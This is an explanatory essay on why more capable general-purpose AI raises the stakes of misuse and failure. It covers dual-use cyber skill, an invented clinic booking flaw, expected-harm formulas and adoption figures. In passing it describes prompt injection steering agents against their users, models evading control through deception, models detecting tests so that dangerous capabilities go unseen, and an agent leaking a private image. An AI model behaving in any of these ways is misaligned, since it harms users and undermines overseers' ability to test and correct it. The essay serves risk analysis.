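# Why more capable general-purpose AI raises the stakes for society: dual-use capabilities, wide use and reliance

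## General-purpose models, software flaws and the claim that stakes rise

A general-purpose AI model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, programming and producing images. Companies build one such model into many products instead of making a new model for each job. ChatGPT and most other AI assistants run on models of this kind.

Many researchers hold that as these models grow more capable, society has more at stake when someone misuses them or they go wrong. They give three reasons. Some of the models' skills can be used for good or harm, and the main example is the ability to find flaws in software. More people and organisations now use the models. Users also rely on them more heavily, often without checking the output or keeping another way to do the work.

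### One model under many products

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, describes how developers make a general-purpose model. They start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the network and adjust the numbers a little after each mistake. This takes weeks or months and gives the model a broad stock of information. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. Finally, they join it to other parts, such as a chat window, web access and filters against harmful requests, to make a system that people can use. In these terms, GPT-5 is a model and ChatGPT is a system with several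 models inside it.

Many products run on the same model because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), a study of what happens when decision-makers share data and models, points out that developers can justify that cost only by reusing the model many times. So they sell access to it. A firm that wants a customer service chatbot can rent another company's model and add its own instructions and branding. Companies also use models to improve existing products. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) noted in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* that Google Search, with a reported 4 billion users, already depended on the language model BERT as one of its signals, and that the programming assistant GitHub Copilot ran on OpenAI's Codex. By the start of 2026, Bengio, Clare and their co-authors put the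 number of people using general-purpose AI at almost a billion.

A product built on a general-purpose model can do more than its makers intended. In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) give the example of AI Dungeon, a game whose makers had adapted OpenAI's GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found inputs that got the game to discuss any topic, which in effect gave them general access to GPT-3's capabilities.

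An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a command line or company software. The user states a goal, and the model proposes an action, such as opening a web page. Software around the model, called scaffolding, performs the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next action. This loop repeats until the model finishes the task or stops without finishing. A person can read a chatbot's bad answer and discard it, but an agent may have sent an email or changed a file before anyone looks. Bengio and colleagues list a case in which an agent breached a user's privacy by sending a private image to an outside tool, and they conclude that agents' failures can do more harm because people have fewer chances to step in.

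### Misuse and failure

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of a model. Fraudsters, for example, use AI tools to make realistic videos that get them past identity checks. A failure is an output or action that neither the developer nor the user wanted. Bengio and colleagues record, among other failures, a system that cited reduced fares for bereaved passengers when no such fares existed.

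The two problems call for different remedies. A filter that refuses to help fraudsters doesn't stop a model from inventing a fare for a bereaved passenger, and a model that never invents a fare could still make a very good fake video. Greater capability makes the fraud more convincing but tends to make the invented fare less likely, so nobody can infer the trend in one from the trend in the other.

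Some cases are both failures and misuse. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or a database, and an agent that reads them follows them against its user's wishes. This is a failure from the user's point of view, but it is also misuse because the attacker intends the harm, even though the attacker may never have had an account with the developer.

### The life of a software flaw

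Computer security is the best-studied case of a skill that can be used to help or to harm. An invented example can illustrate most of its vocabulary. Suppose that 3,000 clinics run the same booking program. When a patient logs in, the address of their page ends in their patient number, say 4127. The program checks that the visitor has logged in but not that the number is theirs, so any logged-in visitor can change 4127 to 4128 and see the next patient's record.

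That missing check is a vulnerability, a software flaw that lets someone do what the software should forbid. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, such as a short script that logs in once, counts through all the patient numbers and saves every page. If criminals run the script before the program's maker has published a fix, the vulnerability is a zero-day, named for the number of days the maker has had to prepare.

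CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has coordinated the disclosure of software flaws since 1988. Its *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes what happens when things go well. Suppose a security researcher tries the neighbouring number on 3 March and discovers the flaw. She reports it to the maker, or to a go-between such as CERT/CC if she needs one. An analyst at the company repeats her steps to confirm the flaw and ranks her report against others. Programmers then write the missing check and test it. On 20 April the maker publishes the fix with an advisory, a public notice that describes the flaw. The advisory usually includes a CVE identifier, the standard reference number for a publicly disclosed vulnerability. The clinics still have to install the fix, which some do that night and others in August. CERT/CC cautions that real cases sometimes go through these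 phases out of order or repeat one.

An attacker can use the flaw at almost any point along this line. The worst case for the clinics is that a criminal is the first to try the neighbouring number. Then nobody reports the flaw, and the criminal can keep stealing records until somebody notices.

The weeks between 3 March and 20 April are dangerous too, although only a few people know about the flaw. In July 2026 the American agencies CISA and NSA, with Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts, published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, guidance for software makers on handling reports of flaws. It warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may find the same flaw on their own. An embargo with many participants is also more likely to leak.

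Once the flaw is published, the clinics learn that they must act, but criminals who had never heard of it also learn where to look. According to MeriTalk, a trade publication, CISA has written that adversaries often turn vulnerabilities into exploits "within hours of initial public reports". In the example, the flaw stopped being a zero-day on 20 April, but a clinic that waits until August to act leaves itself and its patients exposed for more than three months to a flaw that anyone can read about.

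The guidance advises makers against releasing a fix without announcing it, since users are far less likely to install an update when nobody has told them what it is for. Publishing a vulnerability before a fix is available also carries a risk. CERT/CC's *CERT Guide to CVD* observes that knowledge of a vulnerability can add to the attackers' advantage if the people who run the software cannot repair it. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* therefore aims to have the maker, the finder and the agency disclose at the same time, with clear instructions for users.

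An AI model that reads code well might spot the missing check, confirm the researcher's report or write the repair. It might also use the published advisory to write the script that steals the records. Only the clinics can install the repair, and how quickly that happens depends on how 3,000 separate organisations run their computers.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea that widely shared models concentrate risk took its present form at Stanford University in 2021. Bommasani and colleagues, an interdisciplinary group of more than 100 people, coined the term "foundation model" for what most writers now call a general-purpose model. They rejected "general-purpose" because it didn't convey that such a model is unfinished and that others build on it.

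The first part of their argument concerns what they call homogenization. Over thirty years, AI developers had increasingly come to use the same learning algorithms, then the same network designs, and finally the same models. By 2021 almost all leading language systems were adaptations of a handful of models. An improvement to one of those models could benefit every system built on it, but those systems would also inherit its defects. They compare this to a manufacturing fault in a part used in many cars or airplanes.

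The second part is that nobody can fully list a model's abilities or flaws beforehand, because its abilities emerge in training and are not programmed line by line. Developers who build many products on one model are therefore taking a risk they cannot assess.

This was more a forecast than a finding. The paper said that AI systems "might" all inherit the same biases, and that homogenization is not inevitable. It also allowed that a model capable of toxic output could be tolerable if the firms that adapt it take precautions. Measurements are needed to establish how often a defect survives adaptation.

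Ganguli and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, took up the second part a year later and added numbers. They report that a model's average performance improves smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), so developers can forecast the gain before spending the money to train the model. But particular skills can appear suddenly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time. At 13 billion the figure was 8%, and at 175 billion it was 80%. They compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Because average performance is predictable, investors and companies have good reason to build larger models and deploy them quickly, without knowing everything those models will do.

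To show what can go unnoticed in language models, the researchers had them predict whether defendants would reoffend, a task nobody had designed the models for and one the researchers think nobody should use them for. The cases came from a set of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a purpose-built risk-scoring program. When the description included race, the model wrongly predicted reoffending for Black defendants at 2.21 times the rate for white defendants, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. Smaller models were less accurate but also less biased in this respect. Without a test of this kind, no one would have known about the largest model's ability at this task or its bias.

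The authors conclude from such cases that the risks of harmful behaviour are hard to predict and "may become more severe as the models increase in capability". Their experiments are better evidence that the risks are hard to predict than that they become more severe, because the severity of a harm depends heavily on who acts on an output and how. The experiments recorded what models wrote in a laboratory, and no judge acted on the models' predictions.

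The claim has since appeared in official and semi-official documents. In *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) ask developers to check whether a model could cause severe harm through correlated failures, correlated bias or high-impact misuse. The same month, Bengio (2025) wrote twice in one paragraph of the first *International AI Safety Report* that "the stakes are high".

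The 2026 edition states the reasoning most directly. Bengio and colleagues write in its introduction that the capabilities that make these systems useful also create new risks, since a system that writes working code also helps create malware. They add that misuse and failures can have severe effects once people deploy AI in places such as hospitals and critical infrastructure. The edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, so its list of what models cannot yet do has aged quickly. It also covers less ground than the 2025 edition, leaving out the chapter on bias to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems.

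### What "stakes" means

The stakes in this claim are the gap between the good outcomes and the bad ones. Of the clinics described earlier, one uses a model to draft letters, and a receptionist reads each letter before it goes out. At best this saves a few hours a week, and at worst an occasional faulty letter gets past the receptionist. Another clinic gives an agent control of bookings and repeat prescriptions. At best thousands of patients wait less and the doctors have more time for them, and at worst patients get the wrong medicine. The second clinic has far more at stake, but it may still have made the better choice. That depends on expected harm, a separate calculation that combines how likely each outcome is with how much harm it would do.

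Someone can therefore accept that stakes are rising and believe that AI does much more good than harm. Stakes can also rise while models become more reliable. For example, a model that errs half as often but handles ten times as many prescriptions makes five times as many mistakes. Bengio and colleagues report that AI systems generally became more reliable during 2025, and that companies deployed them far more widely as a result.

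## How capability, use and reliance combine into expected harm

The number of wrong prescriptions depends on how often the model errs and how many prescriptions it handles. The harm to patients also depends on whether somebody notices the mistake in time, and on what the wrong medicine does if nobody does. The argument that expected harm rises with capability has a premise about each of these:

1. Capability raises the severity of the worst uses and failures.
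2. Capability widens use.
3. Reliability lowers checking.
4. Failure rates do not fall fast enough to offset these changes.

A model that issues prescriptions can do more damage than one that only drafts letters, because its errors can injure people. Clinics buy software that works, so a better model ends up in more of them. A receptionist who has read two hundred faultless letters will probably skim the next one. Total harm may still not rise, because a better model also fails less often, so the argument depends heavily on its premise about failure rates.

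Someone who says only that the stakes are rising needs just the premises about severity and use.

### A formula for failures

The expected harm from a model's failures over a year is

H = N × p × (1 − c) × s

N is the number of times people use the model in that year, and p is the share of those uses in which it fails. Users or their colleagues catch a share c of the failures in time, so a share 1 − c goes uncaught. The average severity of an uncaught failure is s, which can be in any unit, such as money, lost hours or days of illness, as long as the unit stays the same throughout.

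Wider use raises N, more serious tasks raise s, and careless checking lowers c. Reliance can lower c and raise s at the same time. A clinic that stops reading the model's letters lowers c, and if it has also dismissed everyone who could write them, it raises s too, because an outage now stops the work altogether.

Here is the calculation for an old model and a new one. All the numbers are invented.

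| | Old model | New model | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses per year (N) | 10 million | 500 million | × 50 |
| Failure rate (p) | 2% | 0.2% | ÷ 10 |
| Failures caught in time (c) | 80% | 50% | × 2.5 |
| Severity of an uncaught failure (s) | 1 | 3 | × 3 |
| Expected harm (H) | 40,000 | 1.5 million | × 37.5 |

The old model fails 200,000 times. Users catch 160,000 of those failures, and the other 40,000 do one unit of harm each. The new model fails a tenth as often per use, but it still fails a million times because people use it 50 times as much. Users catch only half of these failures, and each of the remaining 500,000 does three units of harm. To keep harm at 40,000 units, the failure rate would have to fall 375-fold (50 × 2.5 × 3), from 2% to about 0.005%, or one failure in 18,750 uses.

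Harm per use, however, fell by a quarter, from 0.004 units with the old model to 0.003 with the new one, because the gain in reliability more than made up for the weaker checking and the greater severity. The whole increase in total harm comes from the fiftyfold growth in use. Whether that growth is bad depends on what people were doing before they had the model.

### The same sum for misuse

Expected harm from misuse depends on the number of people willing to try (A), the chance that an attempt succeeds (q) and the damage per success (d). If each person tries once, it equals A × q × d. As another invented example, suppose that 1,000 fraudsters each have a 1% chance of stealing $100,000. The expected loss is $1 million. If a better model raises the number of fraudsters to 5,000, their chance of success to 4% and the amount stolen per success to $200,000, the expected loss is $40 million.

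User checks don't help here, because the user wants the harmful output. The developer's safeguards and the victim's defences can still reduce expected harm by lowering q or d. Defenders can also use capable models to strengthen those defences, so greater capability does not necessarily raise q.

Only the harm that the model adds should count. If a fraudster could have made an equally convincing video with ordinary editing software, the model has added nothing to the loss, although it may have saved the fraudster a few hours.

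### How far use has spread

Of the factors here, N has the best public evidence, though most of it counts users rather than uses. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI’s value hits $500 billion* puts ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million at the end of March 2025, 700 million in August and 800 million in October. The number reached 900 million in late February 2026, according to CTV News. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gave a total of 1.2 billion by 29 September.

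Google reports monthly users instead. SiliconANGLE reported on 11 August 2026 that its Gemini app had passed a billion (*Google's Gemini AI app passes 1 billion monthly active users*, 2026). In October, Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the app had gained 350 million in a year. A monthly count includes people who open the app only once in four weeks, so it makes a product look more widely used than a weekly count would. Adding the two companies' totals would double-count the many people who use both assistants.

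These users are spread unevenly. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that more than half the population used AI in some countries, but probably less than 10% did across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Traffic is closer to what N should measure. Rijo reports that traffic through Google's API, the interface that connects other companies' software to its models, grew by 40% in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI reported more than 15 billion for its own API. Tokens are still an imperfect measure, because an agent may read and write thousands of them to finish one job.

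Agents are spreading fast. In the same announcement, OpenAI counted more than 2 million weekly users of Codex, now the name of its programming agent. By the end of September, Codex and the workplace product ChatGPT Work together had more than 35 million weekly users, and 2.5 million businesses used OpenAI's products, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's developer conference. The two user counts cover different sets of products, so they don't give a growth rate.

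People also use AI more often than they did. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that about half of American adults use chatbots and roughly one in four use them daily. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of US adults who use AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August.

Survey estimates of how many American workers use AI vary widely. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a page that tracks use at work, puts the share at 53% in August 2026. The GenAI Adoption Tracker put it at 45.2% in May, up from 40.7% the previous November (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). The Next Web (2026) cites a Pew figure of only 21%. The estimates differ partly because the surveys define use differently. Gallup's 53% includes people who use AI a few times a year. Only 32% of employees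 use it a few times a week or more, and 16% use it daily.

Daily use also varies widely by industry. Gallup puts it at 44% in technology, 29% in finance, 24% in professional services, and between 8% and 17% everywhere else. The most useful number for estimating N may be generative AI's share of all working hours, which Nordqvist takes from the tracker. That share was only 6.3% in May, although nearly half of workers had used generative AI.

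Figures for firms are less reliable. In August, 49% of the employees in Gallup's survey said their organisation had integrated AI. Gallup also incorrectly presents this as the share of organisations that have done so. A survey of employees gives a company with 10,000 staff far more weight than a shop with five.

### Benefits, and the mistakes people made before

H does not include benefits. In the invented example, the new model succeeds 499 million times and causes 1.5 million units of harm. The benefits would balance the harm if the average success brought just 0.003 units of benefit, a thousandth of the harm caused by one uncaught failure. Many uses would easily bring more than that. The tracker that Nordqvist describes estimates that generative AI saved workers 2.2% of their total hours, or about 53 minutes in a 40-hour week, averaged over users and non-users.

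AI use can be unfair even when its total benefits outweigh its harms. For example, a clinic that lets an AI agent handle prescriptions saves time, but a patient who gets the wrong medicine bears the harm.

The other missing quantity is the harm that would have occurred without the model. Suppose that people used to do all 500 million tasks. They made mistakes in 1% of them, colleagues caught half of those mistakes, and the rest were as severe as the model's. The uncaught mistakes did 7.5 million units of harm a year. Switching to the model cuts that total by four fifths, even though it multiplies the harm done by AI by 37.5.

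The result changes if most of the uses are new. If people had done only 100 million of those tasks before, their mistakes would have caused 1.5 million units of harm, the same as the model's failures cause now. If they had done fewer, total harm would have gone up. The effect of a real model therefore depends on how much of its use replaces something and how much is extra, which user counts don't measure. A patient who asks a chatbot about a rash might otherwise have asked a doctor, searched the web or done nothing, and the net harm from the chatbot's errors depends on which.

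A model may also replace another program. In the experiment on predicting reoffending, a language model was slightly less accurate than COMPAS and treated Black defendants worse. A court that replaced COMPAS with the language model would have added harm, even if that model were much better than its predecessors.

Official guidance already recommends comparisons of this type. Barrett and colleagues build on a framework from NIST, the American standards agency. Under that framework, developers compare a system's expected benefits and costs with appropriate benchmarks and document the likelihood and size of each impact, good or bad.

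### What averages hide

People check some outputs more carefully than others, and this can change the expected harm severalfold. The new model's million failures might consist of 900,000 slips in letters, which would do one unit of harm each if missed, and 100,000 prescription errors, which would do 21. The average severity is still 3. If staff catch 45% of the slips and 95% of the prescription errors, they still catch half of all failures, but the harm is only 600,000 units because few prescription errors get through. If staff catch 55% of the slips and only 5% of the prescription errors, they again catch half, but the harm is 2.4 million units.

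The formula gives the right total only if s is the average over the failures that checking missed, which are the hardest to observe. It is safer to calculate harm separately for each kind of task and add up the results. This also shows where another hour of checking would help most.

Harm from rare disasters is harder to estimate. Suppose that the new model also has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs a billion units. This adds a million units a year to expected harm, which is two thirds of the expected harm from all the everyday failures. Yet there is about a 99% chance that ten years of records would contain no such disaster, and an estimate based on those records would then miss this harm. Disasters are more likely when many failures happen at once, for instance because many institutions run the same defective model.

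Testing before release can fill some of this gap, but less than it used to. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

Expected harm is also the same for a billion losses of one unit each as for one loss of a billion units. A society can absorb the small losses, but it may not recover from the large one. This is a reason to set limits as well as weigh averages. Barrett and colleagues tell developers to set risk tolerances, and they repeat NIST's advice that where catastrophic risks are present, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until developers can manage them. They also want developers to keep track of serious risks that nobody can yet measure, which a calculation of H would tend to count as zero.

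### What would refute the premises

Capability can lower severity as well as raise it. A better model may detect and undo its own mistake before anyone is harmed, although Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems in 2025 still struggled to recover from basic errors in longer tasks. Severity rises mainly because people give better models weightier tasks and more freedom to act, which also lets the models do things nobody authorised. The claim that more capable models raise severity would be false if incident records showed that the worst failures grew no worse across model generations, even as people delegated more. For misuse, the equivalent finding would be that criminals with the newest models did no more damage than criminals without them. If severity rose only through delegation, a clinic could buy the better model and control severity by using it only for letters.

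Use depends less on capability than the totals for ChatGPT and Gemini suggest. Bengio and colleagues report that agents could reliably complete programming tasks that take a human about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year earlier. Yet Pew's share of workers who use AI in their jobs rose only from 16% to 21% between 2024 and 2026, according to The Next Web. Among adults who don't use chatbots, 60% cite lack of interest rather than lack of access or skill. Gallup finds that a manager's support is the strongest driver of widespread adoption at work. Price and convenience presumably matter too. If use grew just as fast for products whose models had not improved, the growth in N would still be real, but better models would not be its cause.

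To find out whether reliability lowers checking, researchers can plant errors in a model's output, vary how often they occur, and measure what share people catch. If people catch the same share when errors are rare as when they are common, reliability does not lower checking. Surveys of editing are a poor substitute, because a person can fix the tone of a letter and miss a wrong dose in it, or check every figure and find nothing to change. Ipsos (2026) questioned 1,103 employed Americans in July for the research group Epoch AI, partly about how much they edit what AI produces. Epoch AI reports that workers kept about two thirds of outputs with at most minor edits. This is weak evidence of trust, because they used only 6% without any change, which suggests that somebody had at least looked at most of the rest. Epoch AI also warns that the amount of editing is not a direct measure of quality.

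The premise about failure rates is the easiest to state as a test, but that test is the hardest to carry out. The premise is false for any kind of task where p falls by a larger factor than the other three terms together raise harm. The example required a 375-fold fall, but its numbers were invented. ChatGPT's weekly users grew 2.4-fold between March 2025 and September 2026. If each of them used it as much as before, checked its output as carefully and ran the same risks, a fall of about 58% in the failure rate would have kept harm constant. Those assumptions probably did not hold, given how quickly daily use has grown. To replace them with measurements, researchers would need to follow one kind of task, such as repeat prescriptions, through several generations of models and count the uses, the failures, the failures caught and the injuries for each generation.

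## What makes a capability dual-use

A capability is dual-use when people can use it for both beneficial and harmful ends. The ability to find the missing check in the clinics' booking program is one example. The term predates today's AI models, and its meaning has changed over time.

### From goods to research to models

The term "dual use" comes from arms control. The earliest use that *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* (Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens, 2026) found dates from 1993, in a passage about products that have legitimate applications but can also help make weapons of mass destruction. The idea is much older, since medieval bowmen used their bows for both hunting and war.

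In export law, a dual-use item is one that people can use for both civil and military purposes. The European Union's definition includes software, according to EUR-Lex, its legal database. An annex lists most of these items, including nuclear materials, lasers and avionics, but an unlisted item still needs authorisation if its intended use is, for example, in chemical weapons. The American definition has widened. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Dual use exports* (2010) contrasted commercial applications with military and other strategic ones, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013) added terrorism.

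A use can be good or bad whether it is civilian or military. Fraud, for example, is civilian and harmful. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens mention a military use that few people would object to, a brain scanner for soldiers who may have blast injuries. They conclude that the label "dual-use" can describe a technology but cannot settle whether a given use is right.

Biologists gave the term its moral sense. The US National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), usually known as the Fink report, quoted the arms-control definition but used "dual use dilemma" for a different problem, that the same techniques can serve both human betterment and bioterrorism. As *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* points out, the report also shifted attention from technologies, the focus of earlier policies such as export controls, to research itself.

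The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons but permits research for peaceful or defensive purposes, and many methods for making weakened live vaccines can also be used for offensive purposes. The committee held that nobody can draw the line between legitimate and prohibited research in advance, define it categorically or verify it from a distance. A list of forbidden items therefore could not separate the two.

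President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 applied the term to AI. NTIA's *Glossary*, published by an agency of the US Commerce Department, gives the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model". Such a model learns from broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and works in many contexts. It also performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order gave three examples:

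- making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities
- evading human control through deception.

A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards.

The last example stretches the term, because a model can deceive its overseers without anyone putting it to a harmful use. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). A later order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concentrates on cyber skill. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likens this later order's approach to controls on sensors, lasers and avionics, which brings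 the term back towards its origins in export law.

### The objection that everything is dual-use

Almost any tool can be used for harm, so a sceptic may doubt that the term "dual-use" means anything. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (van Miltenburg, 2025) reports a survey of researchers who work on text-generating systems about the harms their field might cause. One of the 23 respondents called the question ridiculous, since the answer for "matches, a hammer, a kitchen sink" depends only on how creative one wants to get. Van Miltenburg agrees that people can misuse anything, but replies that academics have a privileged position and should ask how their work affects society. That is a good reason for researchers to think about misuse, but it does not explain how a language model differs from a hammer.

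A broad definition makes the objection stronger. Van Miltenburg counts any unintended consequence that harms people as dual use, so the survey's list of dual-use issues includes the water that data centres consume. Another definition that the survey mentions requires intentional, harmful reuse, which excludes water consumption but still includes the hammer, since someone can deliberately use it to hurt people.

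*One Study, Two Paths* explains that an American advisory board, the NSABB, used the name "dual-use research of concern" for the subset of dual-use biological research that would be especially harmful if someone misapplied it. But in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) judged that the concept of dual use had not clearly identified which research might need extra scrutiny.

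The sceptic is right that a yes-or-no label is of little use, because almost everything gets a yes. It is more useful to ask how far a capability meets four criteria:

1. The worst plausible harmful use is severe.
2. The tool adds a lot to what people can already do by other means.
3. The harmful task closely resembles the useful one.
4. The request does not reveal the user's intent.

Severity and the tool's addition determine how much harm is at issue. The formula for misuse, A × q × d, multiplies the number of people who try, their chance of success and the damage they do. Severity is d, and the tool's addition is the change it makes to any of the three. Resemblance and hidden intent determine how much useful work is lost in preventing the harm. A developer can remove a harmful skill with little loss if useful work doesn't need it, and can refuse harmful requests without refusing many legitimate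 ones if the two look different.

A hammer meets the last two criteria quite well. The swing is much the same whatever it hits, and a shopkeeper cannot tell what a customer will use the hammer for. But shops still sell hammers to strangers because hammers fail the first two criteria. A person with a hammer can injure only a few people and could have used a brick instead.

### Marginal risk

A tool's marginal risk is the harm it adds to what people could do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for assessing the marginal risk of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The analyst first describes a specific threat, then assesses the risk and the defences that exist without such models. The analyst next presents evidence of what the models add, estimates how easily defenders could cope with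 the addition, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues found that some disagreements about misuse arose because studies had covered different parts of this analysis.

In the earlier example of the fraudsters, the better model's marginal risk is $39 million, the whole rise in the expected loss.

How much risk a model adds depends on whether it is compared with no AI at all, last year's model or a competitor's. Suppose each new release raises the expected loss from fraud by 10%. Every developer can truthfully say its own release made little difference, yet after ten releases the loss is 2.6 times what it was. If two companies release equally good models in the same week, each can point to the other's model and put its own added risk at zero. Comparing a model with those already available is suitable for deciding on one release, but judging whether the stakes for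 society have risen requires a comparison with an earlier point.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studies the marginal benefit of access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations for defensive work. Mosk compares large American firms that had the model mainly with Chinese technology firms that Anthropic's terms excluded. The excluded firms could still use other models, such as those from DeepSeek, so the results measure what access to Mythos Preview added beyond the AI tools available to the Chinese firms. Mosk warns against reading the results as the effect of AI compared with no AI.

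The harm from a refusal also depends on whether the person can get the information elsewhere. If a filter blocks a doctor's question and the doctor finds the answer in a textbook, the doctor loses a few minutes.

### Four cases

The table gives rough judgements for four capabilities of general-purpose models.

| Capability | Severity of harmful use | What a capable model adds | Resemblance to useful task | Does the request reveal intent? |
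|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a software flaw | High once someone has an exploit | A lot | Same task | Rarely |
| Writing a working exploit | High | A lot | Close until the last steps | Sometimes |
| Persuasive writing | Low per text, higher in bulk | Volume, tailoring and some skill | Very close | Sometimes |
| Advice on pathogens | Extreme | Uncertain, probably more for novices | Close in some research, weak elsewhere | Sometimes, but rarely in research |

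Epoch AI points out that a software flaw does no damage until somebody has an exploit for it. A model's contribution is clearest where existing methods have failed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used program for encoding and decoding video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw.

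A request to check a program for flaws looks the same whether it comes from the developer, a researcher or a thief. Knowing who owns the code would help distinguish them, but anyone may read open-source software such as FFmpeg.

Writing a working exploit takes an attacker much closer to doing damage. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the greatest concern in Anthropic's internal tests was that Mythos Preview could turn vulnerabilities into the building blocks of exploits and combine these into complete attacks.

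Defenders write exploits too. *AI for Cyber Defense*, a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes how a model can write a proof of concept that confirms or rejects a suspected flaw. But a defender can usually stop earlier than an attacker. To prove the flaw in the booking program, the researcher needs only two test accounts and one page that the wrong account can open. The thief's script has to run through every patient number and save the records, preferably without being noticed. A request for help with those last steps is suspicious, although a tester hired by the clinics to check their alarms might also make it.

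Van Miltenburg notes that persuasive text can help people quit smoking or push them into undesirable behaviour. A letter persuading a patient to take a medicine can use the same techniques as one persuading the patient to stop. The letters differ in whether their claims are true and whose interests they serve, and a model often cannot check either.

Swindlers could always hire writers, but a model lets them produce many more letters and tailor each one to its reader. If the model writes better than the people they could afford to hire, the letters also improve. Some requests are obviously fraudulent, such as one for a message that poses as the reader's bank, but a request for a charity appeal may look ordinary even when the charity doesn't exist.

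**Advice on pathogens.** A disease can spread far beyond its first victims, so the worst outcome is more severe than in the other cases. Even a tiny increase in the chance of such an outcome can therefore add a lot to expected harm. It is hard to establish how much a model's advice increases that chance. The National Research Council wrote in 2004 that information on genetic engineering was easy to find online and that equipment and expertise were available around the world. An expert gains little from a model that repeats such information, but a novice may gain more from one that explains it and answers questions. This is why the 2023 order referred to non-experts.

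Useful and harmful tasks overlap in some vaccine research, but much less for patients, nurses and most doctors, who need to recognise, prevent and treat diseases but not to create them. A developer can withhold the most dangerous help with little effect on these groups, and laboratories that need it can apply for access under their own names.

### Why defenders need the attacker's skill

Cyber is the clearest of these cases because attackers and defenders, in Mosk's words, "race to find the same software flaws". Defenders have no separate, harmless kind of flaw to practise on. The booking program lacks a check in one particular place, and somebody has to find that place before the program's maker can write the repair or the thief can write the script.

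In medicine, defenders can often get around this. A mask gives some protection against a virus that nobody has identified. Software has comparable measures. For instance, the clinics could limit how many records one account may open in an hour, which would slow the thief down but leave the flaw in place.

Suppose a developer trained a model to stop detecting missing checks. The model could no longer review the booking program for them before its release, and it would probably also write worse programs, because it could not distinguish a version with the check from one without it. The clinics' software would then have more flaws, and attackers could still look for them with another model.

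In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that the cyber capabilities of advanced general-purpose models are "inherently dual-use". Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. These companies sell such models and have a commercial interest in the view that nobody can separate the two uses. The booking program example supports the same conclusion for finding flaws, and it doesn't depend on trusting them.

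The conclusion does not apply to all defensive work. The Frontier Model Forum's paper also lists sorting security alerts, searching logs for patterns and summarising incidents, all of which a model could do without being able to find new flaws. A developer could also restrict exploit writing more tightly than flaw finding, since defenders often need only a simple proof that a flaw exists. Or it could keep the whole skill in the model and restrict who may use it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

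### How cyber skill grows out of general skill

Anthropic says it "did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities". It says they emerged from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and that the same improvements made the model better at both patching and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Ordinary programming involves most of the steps. To add a feature to the booking program, a programmer has to trace the patient number from the web address to the database. A reviewer compares what the code does with what it should do, and may notice that it never checks whose number this is. When a program fails, the programmer guesses the cause and runs a test. Even the thief's script is mostly a loop that counts upwards, which beginners learn to write in their first weeks.

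Autonomy lets a model carry out these steps together, working through many files and discarding wrong guesses without waiting for a person. Mosk describes how Mythos Preview reads the code, forms hypotheses about where the program might fail, tests them and returns a report with a working exploit.

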